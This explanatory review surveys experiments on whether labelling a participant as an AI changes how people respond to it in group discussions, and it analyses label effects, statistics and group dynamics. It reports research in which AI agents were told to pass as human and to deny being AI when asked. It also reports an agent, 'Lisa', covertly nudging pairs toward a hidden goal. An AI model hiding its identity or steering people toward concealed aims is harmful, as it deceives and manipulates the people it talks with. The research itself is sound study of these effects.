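# Does Disclosing That a Participant Is an AI Change How People Respond to It in Group Discussion?

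## What counts as disclosure and how its effect is measured

AI disclosure means telling people that a participant in a conversation, or the author of a text, is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tests the logic of this rule experimentally. Most experiments on such notices present one person with one chatbot or one message. Fewer place a labelled AI in a group, where people also watch and answer one another.

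In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran text chats that included a bot built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In a ten-minute chat of this kind, five people might argue about whether AI belongs in healthcare. A few minutes in, the bot, "Alex", might ask whether anyone has considered that AI could spot rare symptoms that doctors miss. Depending on the group, the tag beside the message reads "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)".

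With the plain tag, the group has to guess whether the participant is an AI, although a first name hints at a person. A "Moderator" could be a human or a machine. Only the tag with "AI" in it is *identity disclosure*, which means telling people, by a name tag, banner, notice or statement, that a participant is an AI. *Intent disclosure* would also mean telling the group what the AI's makers have set it up to do, such as raise neglected arguments or win support for a policy.

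The wording of two tags affects what a comparison between them measures. Comparing "Alex" with "Alex (AI Participant)" comes close to isolating the effect of the word "AI". The same experiments used a fourth tag, "Alex (AI Moderator)", but comparing it with "Alex" doesn't isolate that effect, because it also adds a role and the researchers highlighted moderators' messages in orange.

### Stated, perceived and true identity

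A partner's *stated identity* is what the researchers tell participants it is, whether or not that is true. Its *perceived identity* is what participants believe it is, whatever anyone told them. Its *true identity* is what it actually is. These three often differ, and experiments vary different ones.

Label experiments usually hold the participant's true identity fixed and change what people are told about it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide money in groups of three. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to their opponents as AI. Since humans made all the decisions under both labels, a difference in how opponents treated players labelled AI and players labelled human suggests an effect of the label. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello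 and colleagues (2025), everyone talked with an AI, which the researchers introduced to some participants as an AI and to others as a human expert. Both designs require deceiving some participants, and not everyone believes what they are told. In the bargaining game, 9.2% of players said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels.

Other studies vary whether a teammate is an AI without telling participants. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AI teammates in some groups but not others, gave everyone a neutral name (Kevin, Stuart or Bob), and asked participants at the end whether each teammate had been human, AI or "not sure". This design shows how an undisclosed AI affects a group, but it gives no direct evidence about the effect of labels because no participant saw one.

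### Which comparison answers which question

A legislator considering a label requirement needs a comparison between an AI label and no label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that the unlabelled message is the right baseline, because most proposed rules would leave human-written content unlabelled. The result of this comparison depends heavily on who or what people assume wrote a message when they aren't told.

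Comparing an AI label with a human label shows how differently people treat the same words when they attribute them to a machine or to a person. But the human label can itself affect responses. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) introduced their chatbot to some participants as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. They acknowledge that a gap between the labels could come from distrust of the AI or from those human roles seeming unusually neutral.

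The remaining comparison groups people by what they believed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to debate either a person or GPT-4, then asked which they thought they had faced. Those who believed they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement. Salvi and colleagues warn that being persuaded may have led to the belief, rather than the reverse, because unusually well-written arguments might have both persuaded participants and made them guess that an AI wrote them.

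Only the two comparisons between labels support a causal conclusion without further assumptions, because researchers can randomise labels but not beliefs. Excluding participants after assignment weakens even these comparisons. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 participants who doubted the claim that their partner was human, so everyone left in the human-label group believed the label, but they applied no equivalent screen to the AI-label group. The researchers acknowledge that they may have kept the people most open to influence by a chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues took the safer approach of analysing the full sample first and the believers separately.

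### How much a label can show

A label informs only those who did not already think they were dealing with an AI. A simple formula captures this:

**effect of a label = change in the share of people who believe the partner is an AI × effect of that belief**

Suppose, for illustration, that people find a partner 5 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale when they believe it is an AI. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of readers thought an unlabelled message was AI-written, and about 95% thought so when it carried an AI label. With that increase of 64 percentage points, the label's effect would be 0.64 × 5, or about 3.2 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI, with or without a notice. If a label raised the share from 98% to 99%, its effect would be only 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 points. The effect of the belief is the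 same in both cases, but the label has less effect in the second because almost everyone already knows they are talking to an AI.

The same arithmetic explains why the measured effect of an AI label tends to be larger when the comparison is a human label than when it is no label. Gallegos and colleagues report that 89.3% of those who saw a human label believed it, so at most 10.7% thought the author was an AI. Raising that share to 95% is an increase of at least 84 points, which would produce a label effect of at least 4.2 points under the assumed belief effect of 5 points. Two experiments could therefore report different label effects even if people reacted to AI the same way in both.

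The starting share may be low in group chats. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues identified only 30.8% of their unannounced AI teammates as AI. Vuk and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they thought Alex was an AI, so the first term of the formula is unknown for their experiment.

The formula rests on three questionable assumptions. First, it counts people who answer "not sure" as not believing. About 30% of readers of the unlabelled message gave that answer, and counting each of them as half a believer reduces the 3.2 points to roughly 2.5. Second, it assumes that the belief has the same effect on everyone, but people who never suspect an AI may well react more strongly on finding out than people who already suspected one. Third, it assumes that a label works only through belief about identity. The AI label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues described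 an "expert AI model", so it also implied competence.

Asking people whether they remember the label can't replace asking them what they believe. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of participants who saw no label said they remembered one.

### Persuasion, trust, engagement and uptake

*Persuasion* is the change in a person's stated attitude from before to after a message or conversation. *Trust* is how honest, fair or competent people judge a partner to be and, in games, how much they will risk on the partner behaving well. An *AI penalty* occurs when people rate something lower, trust it less or cooperate with it less because they know or believe it is an AI. Researchers who study games usually call this the machine penalty. *Engagement* is how much people take part, which researchers can measure in messages, replies or minutes. *Uptake* occurs when people repeat, answer or build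 on a point that the AI introduced.

A label can change one of these measures without changing the others. Someone who quotes Alex's argument to rebut it shows uptake and engagement but no persuasion. A reader may think less of a source and still find its facts convincing, and Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of political content did not reliably predict how much it changed people's minds. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who used the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no banner and others saw one of three, the plainest of which read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

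Two outcomes can also be correlated across individuals without a label changing both. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that, among players with an AI-labelled teammate, those who reported more trust contributed more. Yet average trust ratings did not differ significantly between these players and those whose teammate was labelled human.

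Engagement is the hardest of the four to study in a paid experiment. Vuk and colleagues' participants had to contribute to the chat to receive payment, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation before participants could move on. Outside an experiment, a person who dislikes talking to a bot can leave.

### Small effects and missing effects

Studies measure these outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into a *standardised effect* by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. For example, if labelling a chatbot as an AI reduces the average change in people's answers by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation is 25 points, the standardised effect is 1/25, or 0.04.

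Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. A 95% *confidence interval* shows the uncertainty as a range, calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.1. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes it as a common mistake to conclude from such a result that there is no effect, because a study that is too small will also miss real effects.

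An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a limit, say 5 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 5 points or more and one against a gain of 5 or more. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. With 1,000 people and an observed loss of 1 point, that interval runs from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 1.6, so the equivalence test succeeds. With only 200 people and the same observed loss, it runs from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 4.8, so the equivalence test fails. The difference is non-significant in both cases, but with 200 people a loss of 6 points remains quite possible.

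Godazgar and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether the pay gap between players presented as human and as AI changed when they described the AI as a person's delegate instead of an independent agent. The change was far from significant (p = 0.848), but the equivalence test also failed (p = 0.051) because the 90% interval extended to £0.072 on one side, past the limit of £0.071.

The conclusion therefore depends on the limit, and some fields have a natural way to set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients begin to say they feel slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Attitudes to public policy have no such obvious threshold. Godazgar and colleagues chose 0.20 standard deviations and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr about 0.15, but a reader may reasonably want a smaller limit for a chatbot that talks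 to millions of voters.

Passing the test is also evidence only about the effect of the label, not about the effect of believing that a participant is an AI. If a label shifts belief by one percentage point, even a belief effect of 50 points would appear as half a point, well within either limit.

### Why the group is the unit

In group chat studies, researchers randomise whole groups, as Vuk and colleagues did, and show everyone in a group the same tag. If one member saw "Alex" and another saw "Alex (AI Participant)", the second could tell the first that Alex is an AI.

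The analysis also has to account for the groups, because people in a conversation influence each other. If one member picks up Alex's point, the others may spend three minutes on it, so the comments from a group of five are not five independent pieces of evidence. A standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. In Vuk and colleagues' second experiment, ρ works out to about 0.03 for the number of arguments each person made. With groups of about five, their 2,611 participants provided roughly as much information as 2,300 independent people.

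Larger groups reduce the effective sample size far more. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, studied 221 students in nine discussion threads, about 25 to a thread. The same ρ would leave the equivalent of about 125 independent people, and a ρ of 0.1 would leave about 66. The paper describes conversations as path-dependent, meaning that an early reply can determine who joins in and what they talk about. With only nine threads to compare, one lively thread can skew the result.

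Some outcomes describe the conversation as a whole, and no correction is available for them. Yan and colleagues had raters score the quality of each discussion, so their 905 participants supplied at most 572 observations of that outcome, one for each group.

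## Live group discussions with an openly labelled AI

Vuk and colleagues came closest to a direct test of the AI label in live group discussion. They ran two experiments with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants and no AI label. The second, in December 2024, had 2,611 participants and put the label on some of the name tags. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before each experiment. They predicted that the bot would widen the discussion but left the label's effect as an open question. They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2025, and no journal version seems to have followed.

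### How the bot joined in

Participants waited up to five minutes for enough others to arrive and then formed a group of five, or occasionally four. They answered a survey about their politics, their views on the topic and their attitudes towards AI. Then they spent ten minutes typing messages to one another about whether healthcare should use AI.

The bot, called ArgumentBot, worked from a fixed list of 38 arguments about AI in healthcare, each with a short explanation. To make the list, the researchers asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe for their views, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into arguments. Seventeen of the arguments favour using AI, for reasons such as faster diagnosis and lower costs. The other 21 raise problems, such as misdiagnosis and job losses.

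At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model compared the conversation with the list and randomly picked an argument that nobody had mentioned. The bot then posted it in a set form, such as "Have you considered reliability?" followed by a sentence explaining that human limitations don't affect AI's performance. It posted nothing else, so it never answered a reply, defended a point or asked anyone to respond.

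This is a mild test of disclosure because Alex took no side and had nothing to gain from the group. Participants didn't have to decide whether to trust it, only whether its point was worth discussing. The experiments therefore measure whether participants took up the point, and Vuk and colleagues report no measure of persuasion.

To count arguments, the researchers deleted the bot's messages and had GPT-4o match each remaining comment to the list. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of them. If the errors were equally common in every condition, they would make real differences between conditions harder to detect, including any effect of the label.

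### What the bot changed

In the first experiment, groups without the bot raised 14.7 distinct arguments on average. Groups with "Alex" and groups with "Alex (Moderator)" both raised 16.2. The second experiment added the two AI tags, with these results:

| Name tag | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments per person | New arguments noticed | Discussion felt representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
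| No bot | 15.4 | – | – | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.011 | 0.293* | −0.074 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | 0.060 | 0.189* | −0.148* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | 0.152* | 0.173* | −0.193* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | 0.231* | 0.164* | −0.185* |

The last three columns give standardised differences from the groups without a bot, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones. One standard deviation in arguments per person is about 2.6, so the unlabelled moderator's 0.231 is a difference of roughly 0.6 arguments per person.

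Groups gained about one to two arguments each, and the bot inserted three. Anyone who repeated or answered one of the bot's points was counted as mentioning it, so picking up one or two of the three could explain a group's whole gain. Vuk and colleagues think the messages may also have prompted new ideas, and give an example. The bot, labelled "Alex (Moderator)", raised AI's ability to spot rare symptoms. One participant agreed and added that AI could replace a nurse in detecting problems, and another then asked about mass unemployment among nurses. In a second excerpt, the bot, labelled only "Alex", brought up the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems, and the next person to type replied to somebody else. The two excerpts don't show how often participants built on the bot's messages or passed over them.

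Plain "Alex" raised the number of arguments per person in the first experiment (by 0.158) but not in the second. In the second, groups with it still raised a slightly wider range of arguments than groups without a bot. That could happen if each member made as many arguments as members of groups without a bot, but they repeated one another less.

### Two claims about the label

The paper's title says that the bot broadens discussion "Even When Transparently Disclosed as AI". The evidence supports this for the moderator. Groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)" raised significantly more arguments per person than groups with no bot, even after accounting for people in the same group influencing each other. With "Alex (AI Participant)", the gain per person was small and not significant.

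Vuk and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the label had "no measurable impact", based on a comparison of bots with and without the AI tag. Adding "AI" to the moderator's tag lowered the number of arguments per person by 0.079 standard deviations, and adding it to the participant's tag raised it by 0.080. They report p-values of about 0.57 for both, which makes the differences look more like noise than they are.

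An estimate of −0.079 with a standard error of about 0.062 gives a ratio of −1.28, which on its own corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20. The published p-values are higher because of a correction that fits Tukey's, a standard method that raises p-values when researchers compare every pair of conditions, to reduce the risk of finding a difference by chance. The four bot conditions form six pairs, but only two isolate the AI label. A reader interested only in those two comparisons could reasonably use 0.20. Neither difference is significant at that value either, but the correction doesn't measure how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

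The 95% confidence interval for the moderator runs from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.04, and the interval for the participant runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.20. Allowing for the grouping of participants widens each interval by about 0.01 at both ends.

Without a label, the bot moderator added 0.231. The AI tag removed an estimated third or so of this effect, with an interval from no loss to a loss of nearly nine-tenths. The result is similar for the number of arguments per group, where the moderator added 2.0 without the AI tag and 1.2 with it. Assuming about 105 groups in each condition, as the sample size implies, the interval for that gap of 0.8 runs from a loss of about 1.7 arguments to a gain of 0.1.

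Vuk and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their figures allow one, and the result depends on the limit chosen. The 90% interval for the moderator bot runs from −0.18 to 0.02. The test would pass with the limit of 0.20 that Godazgar and colleagues chose for their bargaining game, and fail with the limit of about 0.15 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used for their chatbot. Even 0.20 is too wide here, because a loss of that size would leave the moderator bot with almost no effect.

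A more sensible limit would be half the bot's effect, about 0.12. If the label made no difference, an experiment would need more than 1,400 people per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the label's effect was within this limit, and Vuk and colleagues had about 520.

Averaging the two label contrasts helps only if the label has the same effect on a moderator as on a participant, but the two estimates point in opposite directions. The average is almost exactly zero, with a much narrower interval of about 0.09 in either direction. The participant contrast is also limited because plain "Alex" did not raise the number of arguments per person in the second experiment, so there was no benefit for an AI tag to remove.

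### Does an AI tag weaken a moderator?

Without the AI tag, the moderator outperformed the participant by 0.174 in the first experiment and 0.241 in the second. With the AI tag on both, the moderator's advantage shrank to 0.082 and was no longer significant. People may defer to a moderator but not to an AI moderator, though these results don't establish that.

To tell whether the advantage changed, we need to test the difference between the two results, because one can be significant and the other not even when they don't differ significantly from each other. The advantage fell by 0.159, from 0.241 to 0.082, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.33 and a p-value of about 0.07. The AI tag may well have reduced the moderator's authority, but the experiment can't settle it. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project whose live-discussion experiment is still under way, gives some reason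 to expect a reduction, because people rating single facilitator messages scored identical ones lower when they were labelled as AI.

Besides the role, the orange highlighting may have contributed to the moderator's advantage by making people notice the moderators' messages more. The highlighting doesn't affect the comparison between the two moderators, since both had it. In the first experiment, the advantage also disappears in the group totals, where both kinds of group averaged 16.2 arguments.

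### What the unlabelled groups may have guessed

Vuk and colleagues report no measurable difference between tagging the bot as AI and giving no information about what it was. They describe the bot as "presented as human or AI", but no tag presented it as human, so the result is little evidence of how people would treat the same messages from a person.

The paper also does not report whether people thought Alex was an AI. Its "form of manipulation check" was a question about how many new arguments people noticed. The answers confirm that participants saw Alex's contributions, but not that they read the tag or believed it.

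Attentive participants could have noticed clues that Alex was a bot. Its messages all opened with the same words and came at set times, and it never responded to replies. In the published excerpts, the humans appear under surnames such as Hubbard, Morales and Baldwin, while the bot has a first name. Participants had also just answered questions about their attitudes towards AI.

Suppose half of the people who saw "Alex (Moderator)" had already guessed it was a bot, and nearly everyone who saw "Alex (AI Moderator)" knew. The label would then have changed what only about half the participants believed, so the effect of knowing would be about twice the effect of the label, or roughly −0.16 instead of −0.08.

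Because the discussions were about AI, the label may have affected how people judged the bot's arguments differently depending on whether they favoured AI. People might discount a claim from "Alex (AI Participant)" that AI can make medicine more objective, because it seems self-interested, but find its warning that AI can misdiagnose people more credible, because it looks like an admission. The bot drew both kinds of argument from the list at random and the analysis pools them, so these effects could cancel out. Vuk and colleagues also warn that people may be more open to new arguments on this topic than on one where they have already taken sides.

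They contrast their result with survey evidence of an AI penalty in deliberation, and suggest that people may care less about who sends a message than researchers assume, or may have grown used to AI. Both explanations are plausible, but a bot that posts three neutral prompts also gives people little reason to penalise it.

### Balance and the feeling of representation

Vuk and colleagues expected the bot to even out participation and found no sign of this under any label, but their measure could hardly have detected it. They divided each person's number of comments by the group average, then compared the mean of these ratios between conditions. Within a complete group, that mean is always 1. If one person posts 21 comments and four others post one each, the ratios are 4.2 and four times 0.2, which average 1, just as they would if everyone had posted five. A change in balance would appear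 in the spread of the ratios, which they did not test. The near-zero results, from −0.015 to 0.002 in the second experiment, are therefore not evidence that either the bot or its label left participation unchanged.

The survey answers are more informative and less favourable to the bot. In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions agreed less that everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute. The drop was 0.203 for the moderator, 0.163 for the AI moderator, 0.144 for the participant and 0.121 for the AI participant. If anything, the drop was slightly smaller with the AI tag. In the first experiment, the bot made no detectable difference to this rating.

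Participants rated how well the discussion represented their own views, how freely they could speak, and whether it included perspectives from marginalised groups. The average of these ratings, which measured representativeness, fell in every bot condition. The fall was significant for "Alex (AI Participant)" but not for plain "Alex". These two conditions differed by only 0.074, with an interval from about −0.19 to 0.05, so the result is weak evidence that people feel less represented once they know a participant is an AI. The two moderator conditions differed by 0.008.

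People with plain "Alex" noticed more new arguments than people with "Alex (AI Participant)", by 0.104 standard deviations, the largest gap between the two groups on any survey question. That gap isn't significant either, and it is the largest of several, so it could well be due to chance, though perhaps participants skim messages from an AI.

Vuk and colleagues suggest two reasons why people felt less represented in a discussion that covered more ground. Many participants found the ten-minute limit too short, and the bot tended to change the subject. The expert list also left out fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt further from the centre of the discussion. None of these explanations depends on the bot being labelled as an AI.

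### Pressure from a majority of known AIs

ArgumentBot never disagreed with anyone. In the following studies, openly artificial agents expressed opinions, joined as group members or ran the meeting. These studies can show which kinds of influence remain when people know they are dealing with an AI. None of them varied disclosure, so they can't measure its effect.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, placed one person in a text chat with one, three or five AI agents. The instructions said that the agents were AI, and *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), NUS Computing's account of the research, stresses that participants always knew this. The agents had cartoon faces and names such as Bella and Cody. A separate host agent introduced the topics and invited each agent to speak.

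Every participant discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. All three conditions used the same arguments in the same order, presented either by one agent or by three or five agents taking turns. This separates the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the amount of argument. The analysis covers 93 people, about 30 in each condition.

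When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away. The 0.67-point difference is statistically significant, but the sample was so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points. The difference also came largely from one topic, since the number of agents had no effect on people's views about self-driving cars.

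More participants reported feeling pressure to agree when there were more agents: one person (3%) with a single agent, four (12%) with three and six (20%) with five. One participant compared the experience to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants with five agents also rated the pressure significantly higher than those with one, on both topics.

The number of agents did not change how much participants said they accepted the agents' opinions as information. Psychologists distinguish *normative influence*, the wish to fit in with a group, from *informational influence*, the use of other people's opinions as evidence about what is true. Agreement among five chatbots is little evidence because they may well be running on the same system, whereas five people may have reached their view independently. Song and colleagues suggest that participants reasoned this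 way but still felt outnumbered.

If so, disclosure might make people less likely to take Bella and Cody's agreement as evidence, without reducing the pressure they felt from it. People who thought the two agents were human could have been influenced in both ways. Testing this would require a condition that hid the agents' identity, which Song and colleagues did not include.

Song and colleagues report a reversal at five agents. People who faced five disagreeing agents did not move significantly further than people who faced one, and some moved away from the agents' position. The researchers attribute this to *reactance*, the tendency to resist when persuasion feels like a threat to one's freedom, but they did not measure reactance. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because a significant result for three agents and a non-significant one for five does not establish a difference between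 three and five. In open-ended answers, the share of people who reported some change of opinion kept rising, from 18% with one disagreeing agent to 29% with three and 37% with five. The participants who faced five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce, so age may account for part of any difference between the conditions.

The conditions also differ in that several agents can endorse one another, while a single agent has nobody to back it up. The agents in this experiment did so with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", and the host pointed out when they agreed. The experiment therefore shows the influence of a visibly united group, and AIs that merely happened to hold the same view might have less influence.

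### Manners towards an AI colleague

In Song and colleagues' study, each participant was the only human in the chat. A second human changes how people treat the AI, because they have another person to impress or offend. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, where 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video calls with a voice agent called Lisa.

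The researchers introduced Lisa to each pair as an AI agent that takes part in group discussions, but did not mention that it had a preferred outcome in each task and would nudge the pair towards it.

Each pair tried three arrangements. In "Roundtable", Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak during a lull or raise a hand. In "Peripheral", it stayed away from the table until someone pressed a button to invite it. In "Breakout", it was not in the shared call, but each person could consult it in a private room.

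Participants were polite to Lisa, the AI agent, even though they knew it didn't need courtesy. When Lisa raised its hand, they almost always let it speak eventually. They also asked for its opinion when the conversation slowed, sometimes after they had already agreed with each other. This gave Lisa more chances to push its preference. One participant described following "normal coworker norms". Others said they had challenged Lisa more politely than they would have in private because their partner was watching, and one explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans."

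Etiquette also discouraged participants from using the controls. Most pairs who invited Lisa to the table in the Peripheral arrangement left it there for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly annoyed them. Removing it could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay.

Still, knowing that Lisa was an AI gave people some freedom, and they disagreed with it openly. One said, "I don't have to placate her". In the Roundtable arrangement, pairs who had agreed often dismissed Lisa's objections. When Lisa sided with one partner, that person sometimes softened their own position so that the other wouldn't feel outnumbered by a human and an AI. Song and colleagues' chats included nobody who could soften their position in this way.

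Lisa faced much less scrutiny in the private rooms, where there was no audience. One participant asked Lisa about cooking together as a way to bring students closer. Lisa praised the idea and suggested tracing how each ingredient had travelled around the world, which fitted its hidden aim of teaching students to see humanity as one interconnected group. Another pair had chosen cultural experiences as their theme, but after consulting Lisa separately they spent the rest of the discussion on trade. Johnson and colleagues found that people in the private rooms often accepted such suggestions because they sounded like support for their own ideas.

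Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. However, with 18 pairs, the study could have missed sizeable differences, and participants couldn't report influence they hadn't noticed. The study had no condition in which participants knew Lisa's aim, so it can't show whether disclosing that aim would have helped. It does show that knowing only that Lisa was an AI gave participants little warning of its aim.

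### Facilitators that shift the outcome

An AI that runs a discussion can also affect the result without arguing for anything. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately split it again. The researchers divided a real donation of $7,200 according to these decisions, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

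The first experiment, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three language models. The second experiment, with 675 people, compared rounds without a facilitator to rounds with one of two AI facilitators. One mainly summarised the discussion, while the other stepped in when it detected a common problem, such as the group drifting off topic or agreeing too soon. Participants evaluated the AI facilitator in surveys after the rounds.

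The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was the main outcome, but they did shift where some of the money went. The share going to certain charities changed by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $5.50 of every $100. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and 5.5 is the largest shift across nine charities and several facilitators. The largest of many estimates tends to be too high, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller shift for that charity. Even so, a group could easily miss such a shift, because its members would agree about as much as before and could not see how the same discussion would have gone without a facilitator.

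Participants still preferred the facilitated rounds, mostly because they felt these included everyone, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues also found that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had changed the allocations.

This is nearly the opposite of the result with ArgumentBot, which widened the discussion and left people feeling less represented. The tasks differ too much to say why. ArgumentBot interrupted with new topics, whereas these facilitators responded to what the group was doing, and the charity groups had to reach a decision. But the two results are a good reason not to use people's satisfaction with an AI in their group as a measure of its effect on the discussion.

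### When the group discounts the AI

In one group study, believing that messages came from an AI seemed to make them easier to dismiss. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in South Korea that put 96 people in groups of three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI produced its own counterarguments. In the rest, the AI reworded the junior member's message and presented it to the group, hiding that it came from the junior member.

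The AI's own counterarguments made the junior members feel less isolated and more satisfied. With the reworded messages, they participated more but were less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up. Senior members discounted the reworded messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the junior members felt ignored even though the group had heard their views.

This is thin evidence, with 24 groups across three conditions, and no group received the same reworded messages under a human name. The seniors might have dismissed a junior colleague's dissent just as quickly. But the experiment shows that when a group dismisses an AI's message, it can also be dismissing the opinion of a colleague in the room. ArgumentBot's design could not reveal this, because Alex's prompts came from a list of arguments rather than from a group member.

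## Group discussions in which members are not told who is an AI

Vuk and colleagues do not report asking participants what they thought plain "Alex" was. In three other experiments with groups of humans and AIs, researchers asked participants afterwards whether they thought they had met an AI. Yan and colleagues did not mention AI until the closing questionnaire. Chakraborty and colleagues warned everyone that AIs might take part but did not say which members were AIs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*.

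### Guessing who is an AI

Yan and colleagues told participants that their study was an exercise in online collaboration. Groups of three had ten minutes to rank survival gear for an imagined plane crash, settle a dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AIs. The researchers instructed the AIs to pass as people by typing casually, making small spelling mistakes and mentioning everyday experiences. If anyone asked whether they were AIs, they were told to deflect with a line such as "lol, nope, just me here".

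Afterwards, participants judged each of their two teammates:

| Teammate's true identity | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (855 judgements) | 30.8% | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| Human (887 judgements) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The two rows are almost the same, and chance could easily produce the 3.2-point gap in the first column. Participants who answered "AI" were right 52% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked teammates at random, since 49% of the teammates were AIs.

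So the 30.8% mostly reflects a general readiness to suspect teammates, human or AI. If a group's AI is labeled, the other members may conclude that everyone without a label is human, and the 27.6% suspicion of humans should fall. A label could therefore change how people treat each other as well as how they treat the AI, and a study that measures only responses to the AI would miss the effect on how they treat each other.

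Both percentages may overstate how many participants suspected an AI during the discussion. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an explicit judgement may have heightened suspicion, and some participants may not have considered the possibility until they saw "AI" among the answers.

People are somewhat better at telling AI from humans when they judge whole conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used real discussions from Reddit, participants failed to pick out the human conversation in 39% of cases, and longer conversations were not significantly easier to judge. Many participants said the AI-generated conversations were too polite and formal and lacked slang and swearing. A few lines of instruction can remove some of those clues, as the casual typing in Yan's experiment shows.

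Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had earlier found something similar. According to IET, they placed bots with realistic profiles and varied views on world politics in political discussions with people on the social network Mastodon, and people had difficulty identifying them. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), also from Notre Dame, found that people were poor at judging whether a person or a model wrote a post, yet could still feel discomfort when reading generated text. If so, an undisclosed AI can affect people who would answer "human" or "not sure" on a questionnaire.

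### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Yan and colleagues gave each AI one of two personas. The supportive one praised ideas, invited others to speak and built agreement. The contrarian one challenged suggestions, but it was also instructed to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and sometimes annoyed, so the contrarian's effects combine the effects of disagreement and rudeness.

Participants rated their *psychological safety*, or how safe they felt taking risks, raising problems and making mistakes in the group. Two raters who did not know which groups contained AIs scored the quality of each discussion. One contrarian AI in a group with two humans lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.86. One supportive AI raised quality by 0.59 standard deviations but did not significantly change psychological safety.

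Those figures apply only to the film-plot task, which the statistical model uses as its baseline. The averages in the paper's appendix give the same comparisons for the other two tasks. Each number is the difference from all-human groups, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | AI teammates | Film plot | Car dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | One contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
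| Safety | Two contrarian | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Quality | One contrarian | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Quality | Two contrarian | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Quality | One supportive | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |

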